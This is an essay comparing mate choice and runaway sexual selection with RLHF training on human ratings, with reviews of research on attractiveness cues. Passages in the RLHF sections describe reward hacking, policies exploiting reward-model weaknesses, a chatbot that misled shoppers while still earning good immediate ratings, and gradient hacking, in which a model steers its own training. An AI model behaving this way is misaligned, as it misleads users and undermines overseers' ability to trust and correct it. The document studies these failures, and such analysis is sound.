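# Choosing by Appearance: Mate Choice as a Model for Human Raters Who Reward the Surface of AI Outputs

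## How do mate choice and training on human ratings each work?

Mate choice occurs when animals, including humans, favour some partners over others because of traits they can perceive. In training on human ratings, people compare an AI system's outputs, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more of the kind they preferred. Both kinds of chooser rely largely on what they can see, and their choices determine what becomes common.

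Suppose someone asks an AI system how to tell whether a year is a leap year. One answer says in two sentences that the year must be divisible by four, and that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The other has a bold heading, a paragraph on Julius Caesar's calendar reform and a neat list of examples, but it gives the rule as "every fourth year" and wrongly lists 1900 as a leap year. A rater, a person who compares or scores AI outputs, has a minute for the task and picks the second answer. The heading, list and length are surface features, properties of presentation that can change without changing the substance (whether the answer is correct, complete and useful).

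The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) behaved much like this imaginary rater. Over three rounds of scoring AI answers, they treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and they missed factual errors.

### Fitness, sexual selection and signals

An organism's fitness is the number of offspring, or gene copies, it is expected to contribute to later generations. Natural selection occurs when heritable differences between organisms go along with differences in fitness, so the variants that leave more copies become more common. Fitness has several components, such as how long an animal lives, how many eggs it produces and how many partners it wins. Darwin proposed sexual selection to explain traits that seemed to help with neither survival nor fecundity. *The definition of sexual selection* (Shuker and Kvarnemo, 2021) defines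 it as selection that comes from unequal success in competing for access to eggs or sperm for fertilisation. In Darwin's account, the loser of this contest survives but has few or no offspring.

Mate choice is one of several mechanisms of sexual selection, which also include fighting off rivals and reaching a partner first. Mate choice needs no conscious preference. Shuker and Kvarnemo's definition requires only that some trait of the choosing sex, behavioural or anatomical, makes mating or fertilisation non-random in the chosen sex. A female who picks a male with a good territory gets an obvious benefit. If the male supplies only sperm, any benefit must come through the genes of the offspring, and biologists still argue about why such preferences evolved. Choosing by appearance need not be a mistake. Darwin noted that the most vigorous males may also win the most mates, in which case sexual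 selection and the rest of natural selection favour the same males.

A cue is any feature that a chooser reads as information. A signal is a feature that evolved, or that somebody made, to influence the chooser. Janicke and Morrow (2019) write in *Sexual selection* that, cultural constraints aside, women tend to weigh signals of status and resources more than men do when choosing a partner, while men go mainly by cues of youth and fecundity. The distinction between cues and signals also applies fairly well to AI answers. If a model writes longer answers when it has more to report, length is a cue. Length becomes a signal once training has made answers longer because raters liked long ones, and a longer answer may then no longer mean that the model has more to report.

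### From a comparison to a trained model

The modern form of training on human ratings goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train simulated robots on tasks that people can recognise but struggle to specify, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and marked the better clip in each pair, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to train the backflip.

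Developers of language models now use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on good answers written by people. One or more models then produce alternative answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The preferred answer was longer and more courteous, but it was also correct, so the choice alone doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to prefer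 it.

To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each output has a hidden score r, and the probability that output A beats output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to predict how often one beats the other. Suppose the plain leap-year answer, which is correct, has a score of 1.5 and the polished one 2.3. The plain answer then wins with probability σ(−0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 0.31, and the polished one wins 69% of the time. If 1.6 of the polished answer's 2.3 points come from its appearance, the same content presented plainly would score 0.7 and lose to the correct answer 69% of the time. The formula doesn't separate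 points for appearance from points for content. Adding ten to every score would also leave the probabilities unchanged, because comparisons reveal only the differences between scores.

Raters cannot compare every output that training generates, so the developer fits a reward model, which predicts as a single number how much raters will like an output. This is often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that returns that number. The developer adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make slips even when one option is far better. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on these methods, Lambert objects to combining honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's own psychology into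 one number that the developer then optimises hard.

That optimisation is the last step. The policy is the AI model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The developer adjusts it to score highly with the reward model, minus a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of the starting model:

maximise: average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

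The constant τ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/τ), up to a common factor. If the two leap-year answers start out equally likely and τ is 1, the polished one ends up 2.2 times as likely as the plain one, which matches the odds among the raters. If τ is 0.2, it ends up about 55 times as likely. So a moderate preference among raters can become a nearly uniform habit of the model, even when the reward model has copied the raters perfectly.

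Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers often replace raters with automatic checks of the result, so human preference matters most for tasks where no such check exists.

### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) provides a common vocabulary for the two processes. In its terms, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents. Because the goal is hard to observe, the regulator uses a proxy, an observable property that stands in for it. In the paper's opening example, officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and residents began to breed rats. A regulator need not be conscious, so peahens count as regulators because their choices decide which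 males breed.

| Role | Mate choice | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Peahens | Raters, together with the training process that acts on their choices |
| Goal | Fit offspring | Outputs with substance |
| Agents | Peacocks | Candidate outputs, and through them the policy |
| Proxy | Plumage | How good an output looks; later, the reward model's score |

The mate-choice column follows John and colleagues closely. They use the phrase "the peahen's goal" as a convenient shorthand (whether evolution has goals is disputed). The ratings column takes more interpretation because, for AI, they list the system's architecture as the regulator and its objective function as the proxy, and don't include a rater.

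John and colleagues give three reasons for using a proxy, all of which apply to both mate choice and training on human ratings. First, much of what matters is invisible to the chooser. A peahen cannot inspect a mate's genes, and a rater with only a minute cannot check every date. Second, nobody can foresee all the consequences of a choice. Third, choosing consistently between options requires ranking them. In practice, that means a single scale, such as the explicit one given by the Bradley–Terry score.

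Problems arise when selection acts on the proxy and the proxy can be raised without advancing the goal. A bold heading is an easy way to raise a rating, but it does not make the leap-year rule any more correct. John and colleagues describe this as a pressure that other forces may hold in check, so their framework alone does not predict failure in any given case. It also leaves out a difference between mate choice and training on ratings. A peahen's choice directly determines who fathers her chicks, whereas a rater's choice trains a reward model, whose scores then train the policy. The policy is therefore trained on an estimate of the rater's judgement, which is itself an estimate of substance.

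### What "what the rater wants" can mean

The goal in the right-hand column is ambiguous, because people use "what the rater wants" to mean at least four different things.

Training normally uses the choice a rater makes with both outputs on the screen. That choice is less stable than the word "preference" suggests. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then secretly showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, close to the 87% in the original experiment with photographs of faces. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" through the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some of this is probably weak memory, since the page no longer displayed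 the two answers side by side, and some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice. But people also change their judgements when they see the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 58.6% when they had first called one answer only slightly better.

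In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort raters' responses by how much they reveal about the raters' preferences. Some raters have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, some form one on the spot from whatever stands out, and others hold a stable view. The researchers accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality are sound, and mainly doubt those that are value-laden or ambiguous.

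Raters also have stated priorities, which are what they call important when asked in general terms. A rater can sincerely put accuracy first and still pick the answer with 1900 in it. Raters who use the same word may also have different priorities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

The remaining two meanings are the verdict after time and fact-checking, and how well the output serves the rater later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *RLHS*, using a shopping experiment with 200 participants. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then everyone rated the chatbot again. The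 researchers also computed a utility, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise a value up to 1 that fell the more the buyer overpaid.

One chatbot learned from immediate verdicts and the other from verdicts given after a simulated outcome. For both, an AI judge, a language model in the rater's place, supplied the training feedback. Participants' immediate ratings of the two were nearly equal, at 3.74 and 3.69. After the outcome, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%. The immediate ratings did not distinguish a chatbot that misled its users from one that served them. Participants shopped to meet an assigned requirement in ten scenarios, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere, but the four meanings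 can clearly differ.

### Earlier comparisons

John and colleagues credit McCoy and Haig (2020) with bringing this way of thinking about proxies into ecology. An essay by Kidd (2022), *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, compares sexual selection with machine learning more directly. In runaway selection, a preference and the preferred trait increase together because they are inherited together. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which a model acquires its own goal and steers its training to protect that goal. Kidd argues that runaway selection is not gradient hacking, because no agent steers sexual selection. Kidd uses the peacock to illustrate how local search, which improves by small steps from its current position, can lock onto a proxy that is easy to acquire and looks useful, with harmful traits as side effects. Kidd concedes that ordinary neural-network training has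 no population of competing individuals and may get stuck less easily than evolution does.

A commenter on the essay's forum version asked what drives the runaway process. If peahens already favour a moderately long tail and survival favours a short one, the commenter reasoned, the best choice would seem to lie in between, which would damp the process. Kidd replied that longer tails might still indicate fitter males within the usual environment, or that selection might overshoot for a while. Neither explanation relies on the joint inheritance of preference and trait, which the biological models depend on.

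The closest formal link comes from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They show that the average level of a trait in a model's outputs changes during training according to the Price equation, which biologists use for traits under selection. For a trait that can be read off the text, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. A trait spreads if it is more common in the outputs that gain probability, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. In one experiment they trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong one. Raters' taste played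 no part here, so a policy can pick up unwanted habits even from a reward that is accurate.

Their biological example is the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. In 1982 Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Soubki and colleagues treat the tail as a trait that merely accompanies fitness. The experiment seems to show more than that, because Andersson changed only the tail and the females responded to it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes something similar in an AI system. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins, and such mentions became more common. The corresponding test for the leap-year rater would be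 to add a bold heading to the plain, correct answer, change nothing else, and see whether the rater's choice changes.

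## Are symmetry, youth and other signs of attractiveness arbitrary?

Some features that people find attractive are nearly as arbitrary as the bold heading on the leap-year answer, because they have almost nothing to do with health, fertility or the survival of children. Apparent age is plainly not arbitrary in this way, and most other features lie somewhere in between.

"Arbitrary" has two meanings here, and arguments about beauty often switch between them. A standard can be arbitrary because it differs between societies, as table manners do. It can also be arbitrary because the feature predicts nothing that would benefit the chooser, and a taste shared by everyone might still be arbitrary in that sense. *Is the human face a biomarker of health?* (Obrochta, Klimek and colleagues, 2025) borrows two useful terms from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Cue utilisation is how much judges rely on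 a feature, and cue validity is how well the feature correlates with what they are trying to judge.

People often agree about which faces are attractive. *Preferences for younger individuals in facial-attractiveness judgments and online dating profiles* (Li, 2026) describes a 1987 experiment in which adults rated photographs of women, and infants a few months old then looked longer at the faces the adults had found attractive. Infants that young have had little time to absorb a local ideal, so facial beauty cannot be only a fashion. In a later study, raters from several ethnic groups largely agreed about photographs of Asian, Hispanic, Black and White women. Whether these shared preferences benefit the people who hold them depends on the cue.

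### Youth

Both sexes generally rate younger adult faces as more attractive than older ones. The effect seems stronger when men judge women. In one study that Li cites, male raters saw a larger difference in attractiveness between premenopausal and postmenopausal women than between men in similar age groups.

The biology behind this cue is well established. A woman's fertility declines through her thirties and ends at menopause, usually around fifty, while a man's declines more slowly. Other things being equal, a man who ignored age when choosing a long-term partner would have fewer children than one who didn't. Age is also visible, because skin wrinkles and sags, hair turns grey, and faces become less symmetrical. These signs are imperfect, since years of strong sun can wrinkle a fairly young face. Li also cites evidence that structural signs of ageing appear about a decade later in East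 Asian people than in white people, so the same wrinkles can indicate different ages in different populations.

Researchers have had less success showing that people use youth as a guide to fertility. *Participants reporting greater desire to have children demonstrate weaker preferences* tested whether people who wanted children more would care more about youth in a face. Its first study included 149 men and 151 women in Britain, none of them parents, and the men rated 50 women's faces aged between 19 and 55. Across the project, a stronger wish for children went with a weaker preference for young faces. Li later found the predicted pattern in Chinese online dating data, where men who wanted children preferred younger partners more strongly than other men did, and increasingly so as they got older.

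These mixed results concern motive. An evolved taste for youth need not depend on wanting children, just as a taste for sugar does not depend on wanting calories. Youth would remain a valid cue even if no man ever thought about fertility. Li also found that younger women did not have noticeably more feminine face shapes than older women. This is stronger evidence against the usual explanation that men like large eyes and small chins because these features indicate youth.

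### Body shape and weight

Heterosexual men tend to prefer women with a narrow waist relative to their hips. The standard measure is the waist-to-hip ratio, which is waist circumference divided by hip circumference. Attractiveness ratings peak at a ratio of about 0.7, according to Stephen and Luoto in *Physical Cues of Partner Quality*. *Perceived Waist-to-Hip Ratio Predicts Attractiveness, Age, and Parity Judgments* lists samples from China, Germany, Papua New Guinea, Poland and elsewhere that show the preference. Some studies of small-scale societies did not find it, but Lidborg and Boothroyd (2025), in *A systematic review of the association between women's morphological traits and fertility*, suspect this was because of the pictures those studies used. When men can see a figure in profile or in three dimensions, they typically prefer a low ratio, though societies may differ in whether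 wide hips or prominent buttocks matter more.

The most striking evidence that the ratio predicts fertility comes from 500 women at a fertility clinic. Stephen and Luoto report that each 0.1 increase in the ratio went with a 30% lower chance of conceiving in a given cycle. But women at a fertility clinic are an unusual group, and the chance of conceiving in a given cycle is only a proxy for how many children a woman will have.

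Lidborg and Boothroyd therefore looked for studies of actual reproductive outcomes, mainly births. They found 19 articles with 125,062 participants in total, and eight of the articles covered waist-to-hip ratio. In most of the significant results, women with larger ratios had more children, contrary to the theory. This is probably because pregnancy thickens the waist, so the ratio partly reflects past births. Only one of the eight studies measured women first and counted births afterwards, and it found that the ratio did not predict how many children women had by a follow-up five years later.

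A narrow waist may still be useful information because it suggests that a woman is young and has not yet had children. That would matter to a man looking for a long partnership even if she were no more fertile than other women of her age. The evidence for other feminine traits is even weaker. Women with larger breasts had slightly more children in a Spanish sample, fewer in an American one, and neither more nor fewer in a British one. Lidborg and Boothroyd could not find any study of facial femininity that counted children, although researchers very often claim that feminine traits indicate fertility.

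Body weight probably has a firmer link to health than any of these, and it is visible in the face. Raters find faces of intermediate fatness most attractive. In a study that Obrochta and colleagues describe, measurements of face shape in about 270 people accounted for 32% of the variation in body mass index and 21% of the variation in blood pressure. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the statistical model had 27 predictors and would have accounted for about a tenth of the variation by chance. Li also cites a longer-term result, in which ratings of how heavy a face looked predicted weight 36 years later, as well as chronic illness and death. A fuller face may indicate someone who can get enough to eat where food is short, but it more often goes with disease where food is plentiful.

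### Averageness

In this literature, an average face is one close to the typical face of a population, not necessarily one of middling beauty. Francis Galton noticed in the 1870s that a portrait blended from several photographs looked better than the individual faces. In 1990, Langlois and Roggman used computers to confirm that blends became more attractive as more faces were added. Blending also smooths the skin and makes the face more symmetrical, but *Facial attractiveness* (Little, Jones and DeBruine, 2011) describes experiments that held skin texture or symmetry constant and still found a preference for average faces. The preference also appears in Japan and among African hunter-gatherers.

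One explanation is that people with average faces carry more varied genes, which would make them harder targets for parasites. Some evidence supports this. In a study of 80 men and 80 women, the men with more average faces had more diversity in the genes that help the immune system recognise infections (r = 0.42), and in an older study, people with average faces had better medical records. But Obrochta and colleagues also report a study of 590 women in which averageness did not predict infections, and another in which men with more average faces had slightly poorer sperm (r = −0.21).

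Li favours a simpler account, in which typical faces are easy for the brain to process and people tend to like what they process easily. People also prefer typical-looking birds, fish and wristwatches, where mate choice plays no part. If this account is right, the preference for typical faces could be nearly universal and still have little to do with choosing a mate. Typicality would not fully explain beauty, since raters prefer some faces that depart from the average in particular directions, up to the point where the exaggeration looks odd.

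### Symmetry and the British cohort study

There is a large body of theory about symmetry and, by now, one very good test of it. Biologists call small random differences between the left and right sides of a body "fluctuating asymmetry". In theory, because the same genes build both sides, a difference between them reflects how badly infection, hunger or harmful mutations disturbed the person's growth. A symmetrical face would then be evidence of a body that coped well.

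The clearest evidence that people prefer symmetrical faces comes from edited photographs. When researchers make a face more symmetrical by computer, people usually find it more attractive. Little and colleagues report the same result among African hunter-gatherers, and macaques look longer at symmetrical macaque faces. The preference is harder to find in real faces. Li cites two studies from 2024 and 2025 in which measured symmetry did not predict attractiveness in either sex, so people may hardly use symmetry to judge attractiveness outside the laboratory.

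Pound, Lawson and colleagues (2014), in *Facial fluctuating asymmetry is not associated with childhood ill-health*, used data from 4,732 British teenagers to test whether facial asymmetry is linked to childhood illness. Laser scanners recorded each face in three dimensions at about age 15, and the researchers compared the positions of 21 landmarks on the two sides. The teenagers belonged to a long-running study of children born in 1991 and 1992. Over the years, their parents or other carers had reported whether the child had been unwell in the past twelve months, which of ten symptoms the child had shown, and which of a list of infections, from measles to glandular fever, the child had ever had.

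None of these measures was related to asymmetry. The correlations were between −0.021 and 0.009, where zero means no relation and one a perfect relation. The infection count covered 3,758 children, a sample large enough that even a correlation of 0.05 would probably have shown up. The researchers also found no link with health in a separate analysis of 227 children with low birth weight, who were more likely to have had trouble in early development.

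The one relation Pound and colleagues found was that more symmetrical teenagers had scored slightly higher on an IQ test at age eight (r = −0.044 between asymmetry and IQ). Asymmetry accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in IQ, so a short conversation could reveal more about a potential partner's intelligence. Pound and colleagues warn that errors in placing the landmarks might have hidden small associations with health, and that a modern population with vaccines and antibiotics may differ from the ones in which the preference evolved. Obrochta and colleagues studied 292 people aged about 83 and found no relation between the rated symmetry of their faces and their risk of dying over the following seven years.

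Pound and colleagues suggest why people might still prefer symmetry. Some genetic disorders and early injuries produce large, obvious asymmetries, and avoiding partners who have them could be worthwhile. Passing over a healthy person does the chooser little harm, while choosing a partner with a serious disorder may do a great deal, so a preference that extends to ordinary faces could persist even though it is useless there.

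### Attractive faces and immune function

Childhood illness is an indirect measure of disease resistance, and other researchers have tested the immune system itself. The strongest positive results come from small samples of men. According to Obrochta and colleagues, Rantala and colleagues gave 74 young men a hepatitis B vaccine and found that those with more masculine faces produced more antibodies (r = 0.47). The review *Facial Adiposity, Attractiveness, and Health* adds that, in the same line of research, men with fatter faces had a weaker response (β = −0.38), and facial fat statistically accounted for the link between antibodies and attractiveness. Among women, Rantala's group found that facial attractiveness did not predict the antibody response.

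Later studies disagree about whether looks are connected to immune response. *Facial appearance reveals immunity in African men* supports a connection, but not for averageness, which raters also liked. *Attractive and healthy-looking male faces do not show higher immunoreactivity* found no connection.

*Predictors of facial attractiveness and health in humans* tests utilisation and validity on the same people, 101 men and 80 women. Masculinity, symmetry and averageness all raised men's attractiveness ratings, and femininity raised women's. But these features did not predict the participants' immunity to bacteria, with correlations of at most 0.15. In the largest study that Obrochta and colleagues review, with 1,233 people, facial masculinity or femininity was unrelated to diversity in the immune genes. That does not strictly contradict the vaccine result, because an antibody response depends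 on diet, weight and past illness as well as inherited genes. Still, the large effects come from the small samples, as usually happens when findings are due to chance.

If attractiveness were a sign of health, healthier people should also be more successful at finding partners. *The relationship between health and mating success in humans* found that attractive men had had more sexual partners than other men, but the physiological measures of health did not predict the number of partners in either sex.

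### Do attractive people have more children?

Fitness depends on offspring, so the most direct test is to count them. *Physical attractiveness and reproductive success in humans* (Jokela, 2009) used a long-running Wisconsin study of people born around 1939. Raters judged photographs of 1,244 women and 997 men taken when they were about 18, and Jokela compared the ratings with the number of biological children each person had by age 53 to 56.

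Women in the second-highest quarter for attractiveness had 16% more children than less attractive women, while the most attractive quarter had only 6% more. Among men, the least attractive quarter had 13% fewer children than the rest, and the other three quarters did not differ. A higher chance of marrying explained part of these differences but not all. The overall effect was small. One standard deviation more attractiveness went with an increase of 0.06 in relative fertility for women and 0.07 for men.

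*New study finds link between facial attractiveness and lifespan* (2024) reports that among more than 8,000 people in the same Wisconsin study, who finished high school in 1957, the least attractive lived substantially shorter lives than the rest. As with the number of children men had, the difference is between the least attractive group and everyone else. Perhaps faces are more useful for detecting that something has gone wrong than for ranking people who are basically healthy.

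Neither result shows that attractive people had better genes. Little and colleagues note that employers are more likely to hire good-looking people and courts set lower bail for them, and such treatment over a lifetime could lengthen their lives. Attractive people may also have more children because more people want to marry them, in which case the preference itself would cause their reproductive advantage.

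Evidence from outside rich countries is limited. *Male Facial Appearance and Offspring Mortality in Two Traditional Societies* found no relation between men's attractiveness and either the deaths of their children (r = −0.016) or fertility (r = 0.130). With only 65 fathers, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as Jokela's.

*A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes*, by Lidborg, Cross and Boothroyd, examines whether masculine traits go with reproductive success. According to Obrochta and colleagues' summary, stronger and more muscular men did better on measures of reproduction (r = 0.143). For masculine faces the estimate was 0.099, with a margin of error that included zero. Lidborg and Boothroyd also warn that some traits, such as height, went with more success in finding partners but not with more children in populations without modern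 contraception. The number of partners is therefore only a proxy for the number of children, and it sometimes misleads researchers who rely on it.

### The good-genes reading and its critics

According to the good-genes explanation, attractive traits are evidence of heritable quality, which the chooser's children would share. Little and colleagues argue that any link between symmetry and quality, however weak, is enough to favour choosing symmetrical mates. That holds as long as being choosy has little downside. If it means waiting longer or turning down a good father, a correlation of 0.02 may be too weak to justify it.

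The best answer to the null results from those who think symmetry signals health is evolutionary mismatch. Li explains that symmetry may once have indicated resistance to disease, in places where many children fell seriously ill, and that medicine and plentiful food have since weakened the link. This is plausible, and Pound and colleagues admit that their data cannot exclude it. But it also means that most of the evidence anyone can collect cannot count against the theory. If the explanation is right, hardship should still make faces less symmetrical today, and *Socioeconomic Status Is Not Related with Facial Fluctuating Asymmetry* did not find this in Latin American samples. Lidborg and Boothroyd add that a link strong enough to hold on average across the varied conditions of human history ought to hold on average across present populations too. Good studies in places with high rates of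 childhood disease would test the explanation better than more studies of students.

The philosopher of biology Chris Haufe raised a more basic complaint in *Sexual selection and mate choice in evolutionary psychology* (2007), before most of this evidence existed. He begins with David Buss's survey of 10,047 people in 37 cultures. Buss inferred that women evolved a preference for reliable, committed men because such men helped their children to survive. But Buss only asked people what they wanted. Haufe argues that to show the preference is an adaptation, Buss would have to compare the reproductive success of women who have it with that of women who don't, and Buss offered no such data.

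The second study Haufe criticises is by Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill, who predicted that symmetrical men would have more affairs and found that they did. Haufe replies that common sense predicts the same thing if symmetrical men are better looking. He contrasts the study with a model that predicted dung flies would mate for 41 minutes if natural selection had optimised the duration. The flies averaged 36 minutes. A numerical prediction can turn out wrong, so its success is some evidence for the theory behind it. But women would prefer handsome men whether symmetry indicated good genes or people just had a general liking for symmetrical objects, so predicting that preference doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

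Haufe's strongest case comes from red deer. Researchers found that antler asymmetry didn't reflect environmental stress or inbreeding and wasn't heritable. Yet stags with more even antlers bred more successfully. The researchers suspected that matching antlers work better when stags lock them in a fight. A trait can therefore be associated with breeding success without indicating anything about an animal's genes. He adds that a preference for males with poorer survival can also spread in genetic models of mate choice, so it isn't logically necessary that choosers of healthy mates win.

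If people liked symmetry in general, as Haufe suggests, they should also like it in upside-down faces. Li cites an experiment by Little and Jones in which people preferred symmetry in upright faces but not in inverted ones, which suggests that the preference is specific to faces. The experiment may be less decisive than it looks, because people are poor at recognising upside-down faces. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the preference is about people, not that it is informative.

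### Bound feet and neck rings

Some standards of beauty are hard to explain by fertility. For roughly a thousand years, until the early twentieth century, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet in childhood, bending the toes under and the arch upwards so that the foot stayed only a few inches long. Bound feet were considered beautiful and could help a girl marry well, although they made walking painful and some kinds of work impossible. Li also mentions Padaung women in Thailand who made their necks look longer with metal rings, and Ainu women in northern Japan who tattooed moustaches on their faces.

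A bound foot might have shown that a family was rich enough to spare a daughter's labour, but a sign of wealth or status is still a poor guide to fertility. Parents often arranged both the binding and the marriage, so these customs are not a clean record of what men found attractive. A bound foot is also not heritable, so a man who preferred one could not pass it on to his daughters by marrying a woman who had it. Culture can evidently attach great value to a feature that predicts nothing about children, even though people largely agree about which faces are attractive.

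### From informative to uninformative

The evidence supports a rough ranking. The order of the middle rows is a judgement, and better studies could change it.

| Cue | What it predicts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent youth in women | Remaining fertility | Informative |
| Body weight, as seen in the face | Later weight and illness, in well-fed populations | Fairly informative about health |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | Age and past births; no good evidence on future births | Partly informative |
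| Averageness | Genetic diversity and health in some studies, nothing in others | Weakly informative at best |
| Symmetry, within the normal range | Almost nothing about health, a trace about IQ | Close to uninformative |
| Bound feet, neck rings | Nothing about fertility | Uninformative |

The grades matter because a chooser still gains from using a partly valid cue. Suppose someone picks the best of ten candidates on a cue that correlates at r with the quality they care about. If the cue and the quality are both normally distributed, the chosen candidate will on average be 1.54 × r standard deviations above the mean in that quality. With r = 0.4, that is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a substantial gain. With r = 0.044, the figure for facial symmetry and IQ, it is 0.07, or about one IQ point, and with an arbitrary cue it is zero.

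The correlation describes a population at one moment, though, and many generations of choosing by the cue may change it. If it weakens, people who choose by youth or weight will choose less well. A truly arbitrary cue has no such correlation to weaken, so the only losses come from the act of choosing and from carrying the trait.

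## When does choosing by appearance make a trait drift?

If females prefer long tails and tail length is heritable, tails will get longer. How far they go depends mostly on what happens to the preference in the meantime. If it stays the same, the tail moves to a new length and stops there. If the preference grows along with the tail, the stopping point keeps receding, and tails may pass any length that is good for either sex. Drift means a directional change of this kind, which leaves the chooser's goal behind. (Population geneticists use the same word for random changes in gene frequencies, which are a different process.)

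### Fisher's argument

Darwin had taken females' preferences for granted. In 1915 and 1930, the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained how they could evolve. He supposed that a preference was useful at first. Males with slightly longer tails, for example, might fly better and survive longer. Females who preferred them would have sons with the same advantage, so the preference would spread together with the longer tails. Once most females shared the preference, long-tailed males would also win more mates, and this second advantage could make tails longer than is best for survival.

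So far, tail length would only settle at a compromise between attracting mates and staying alive. Fisher then considered how the tail and the preference are inherited. A female with an unusually strong preference tends to mate with an unusually long-tailed male. Their sons grow long tails and their daughters have the strong preference, but all of them carry genes for both, so the two sets of genes build up in the same families. When long-tailed males father more chicks than other males, they also spread the preference they inherited from their mothers, and the stronger preference favours still longer tails. According to Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, Fisher's most famous prediction was that the tail and the preference might increase together at ever greater speed.

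### Lande's model

In 1981, Russell Lande published the first mathematical model to confirm that runaway selection was possible. *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande and Arnold, 1985) restated and extended the model. It applies to species in which males contribute only sperm and every female finds a mate. A female has the same number of offspring whichever male she picks, so her preference has no direct effect on her fitness.

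Let z̄ be the average tail length and ȳ the average preference. The genetic variance G measures how much males differ in tail length for heritable reasons. The genetic covariance B measures how strongly genes for long tails and genes for preferring them go together. In each generation,

change in z̄ = ½ G β

change in ȳ = ½ B β

where β is the force of selection on the tail. It is positive when longer-tailed males leave more offspring, counting both survival and mating success. The halves are there because only males grow the tail and only females exercise the preference. Both equations contain the same β. Nothing selects the preference itself, so it changes only because B drags it along.

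B is measurable, at least in principle. Mead and Arnold describe letting several males breed and then plotting, for each one, the average ornament of his sons against the average preference of his daughters. If fathers of long-tailed sons also tend to have daughters who prefer long tails, B is positive. This can happen even when the genes for the ornament and the preference are on different chromosomes, because choosy mating keeps bringing them together.

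The force β depends on how females choose, and Lande considered three possibilities. A female with an absolute preference has a favourite tail length, whatever the available males look like. With a relative preference, her favourite is some number of centimetres longer (or shorter) than the average male's tail. With an open-ended preference, a longer tail is always better. Relative preferences make the arithmetic easiest, because y is then simply the number of extra centimetres a female would like. In that case,

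β = ȳ/ν² − (z̄ − θ)/ω²

The first term represents mate choice and the second represents survival. θ is the best tail length for survival, and ω measures how far tail length can be from θ before many males die. ν is the females' tolerance, so a large ν means they are not very choosy.

The tail stops changing when the two terms are equal. Setting β to zero gives

ȳ = α(z̄ − θ), where α = ν²/ω²

This is the equation of a line. For any average tail length, however awkward, some strength of preference would hold it in place, so the model has infinitely many balance points.

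Whether a population moves towards the line or away from it depends on B. Let d be the amount by which the average preference exceeds the level that would hold the present tail in place, d = ȳ − α(z̄ − θ). Then β equals d/ν², and over one generation

change in d = ½ β (B − αG)

If B is smaller than αG, the excess shrinks and tail length stops changing. If B is larger, the excess grows, which strengthens selection on the tail and makes the excess grow faster. Selection therefore runs away when B/G > α. On a graph of preference against tail length, the population moves along a path of slope B/G, and the balance points lie on a line of slope α. If the path is steeper than the line, a population that starts above the line never reaches it.

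This agrees with the published result. Lande and Arnold give the line as ȳ = (α + ε)z̄ − αθ and the condition as B/G > α + ε, which they call identical to that of the 1981 model. The constant ε is 1 for absolute preferences and 0 for the other two kinds. Absolute preferences are harder to destabilise because the preferred trait value is fixed and males can catch up with it, whereas a female who wants two centimetres more than average still wants that much more after the average has risen.

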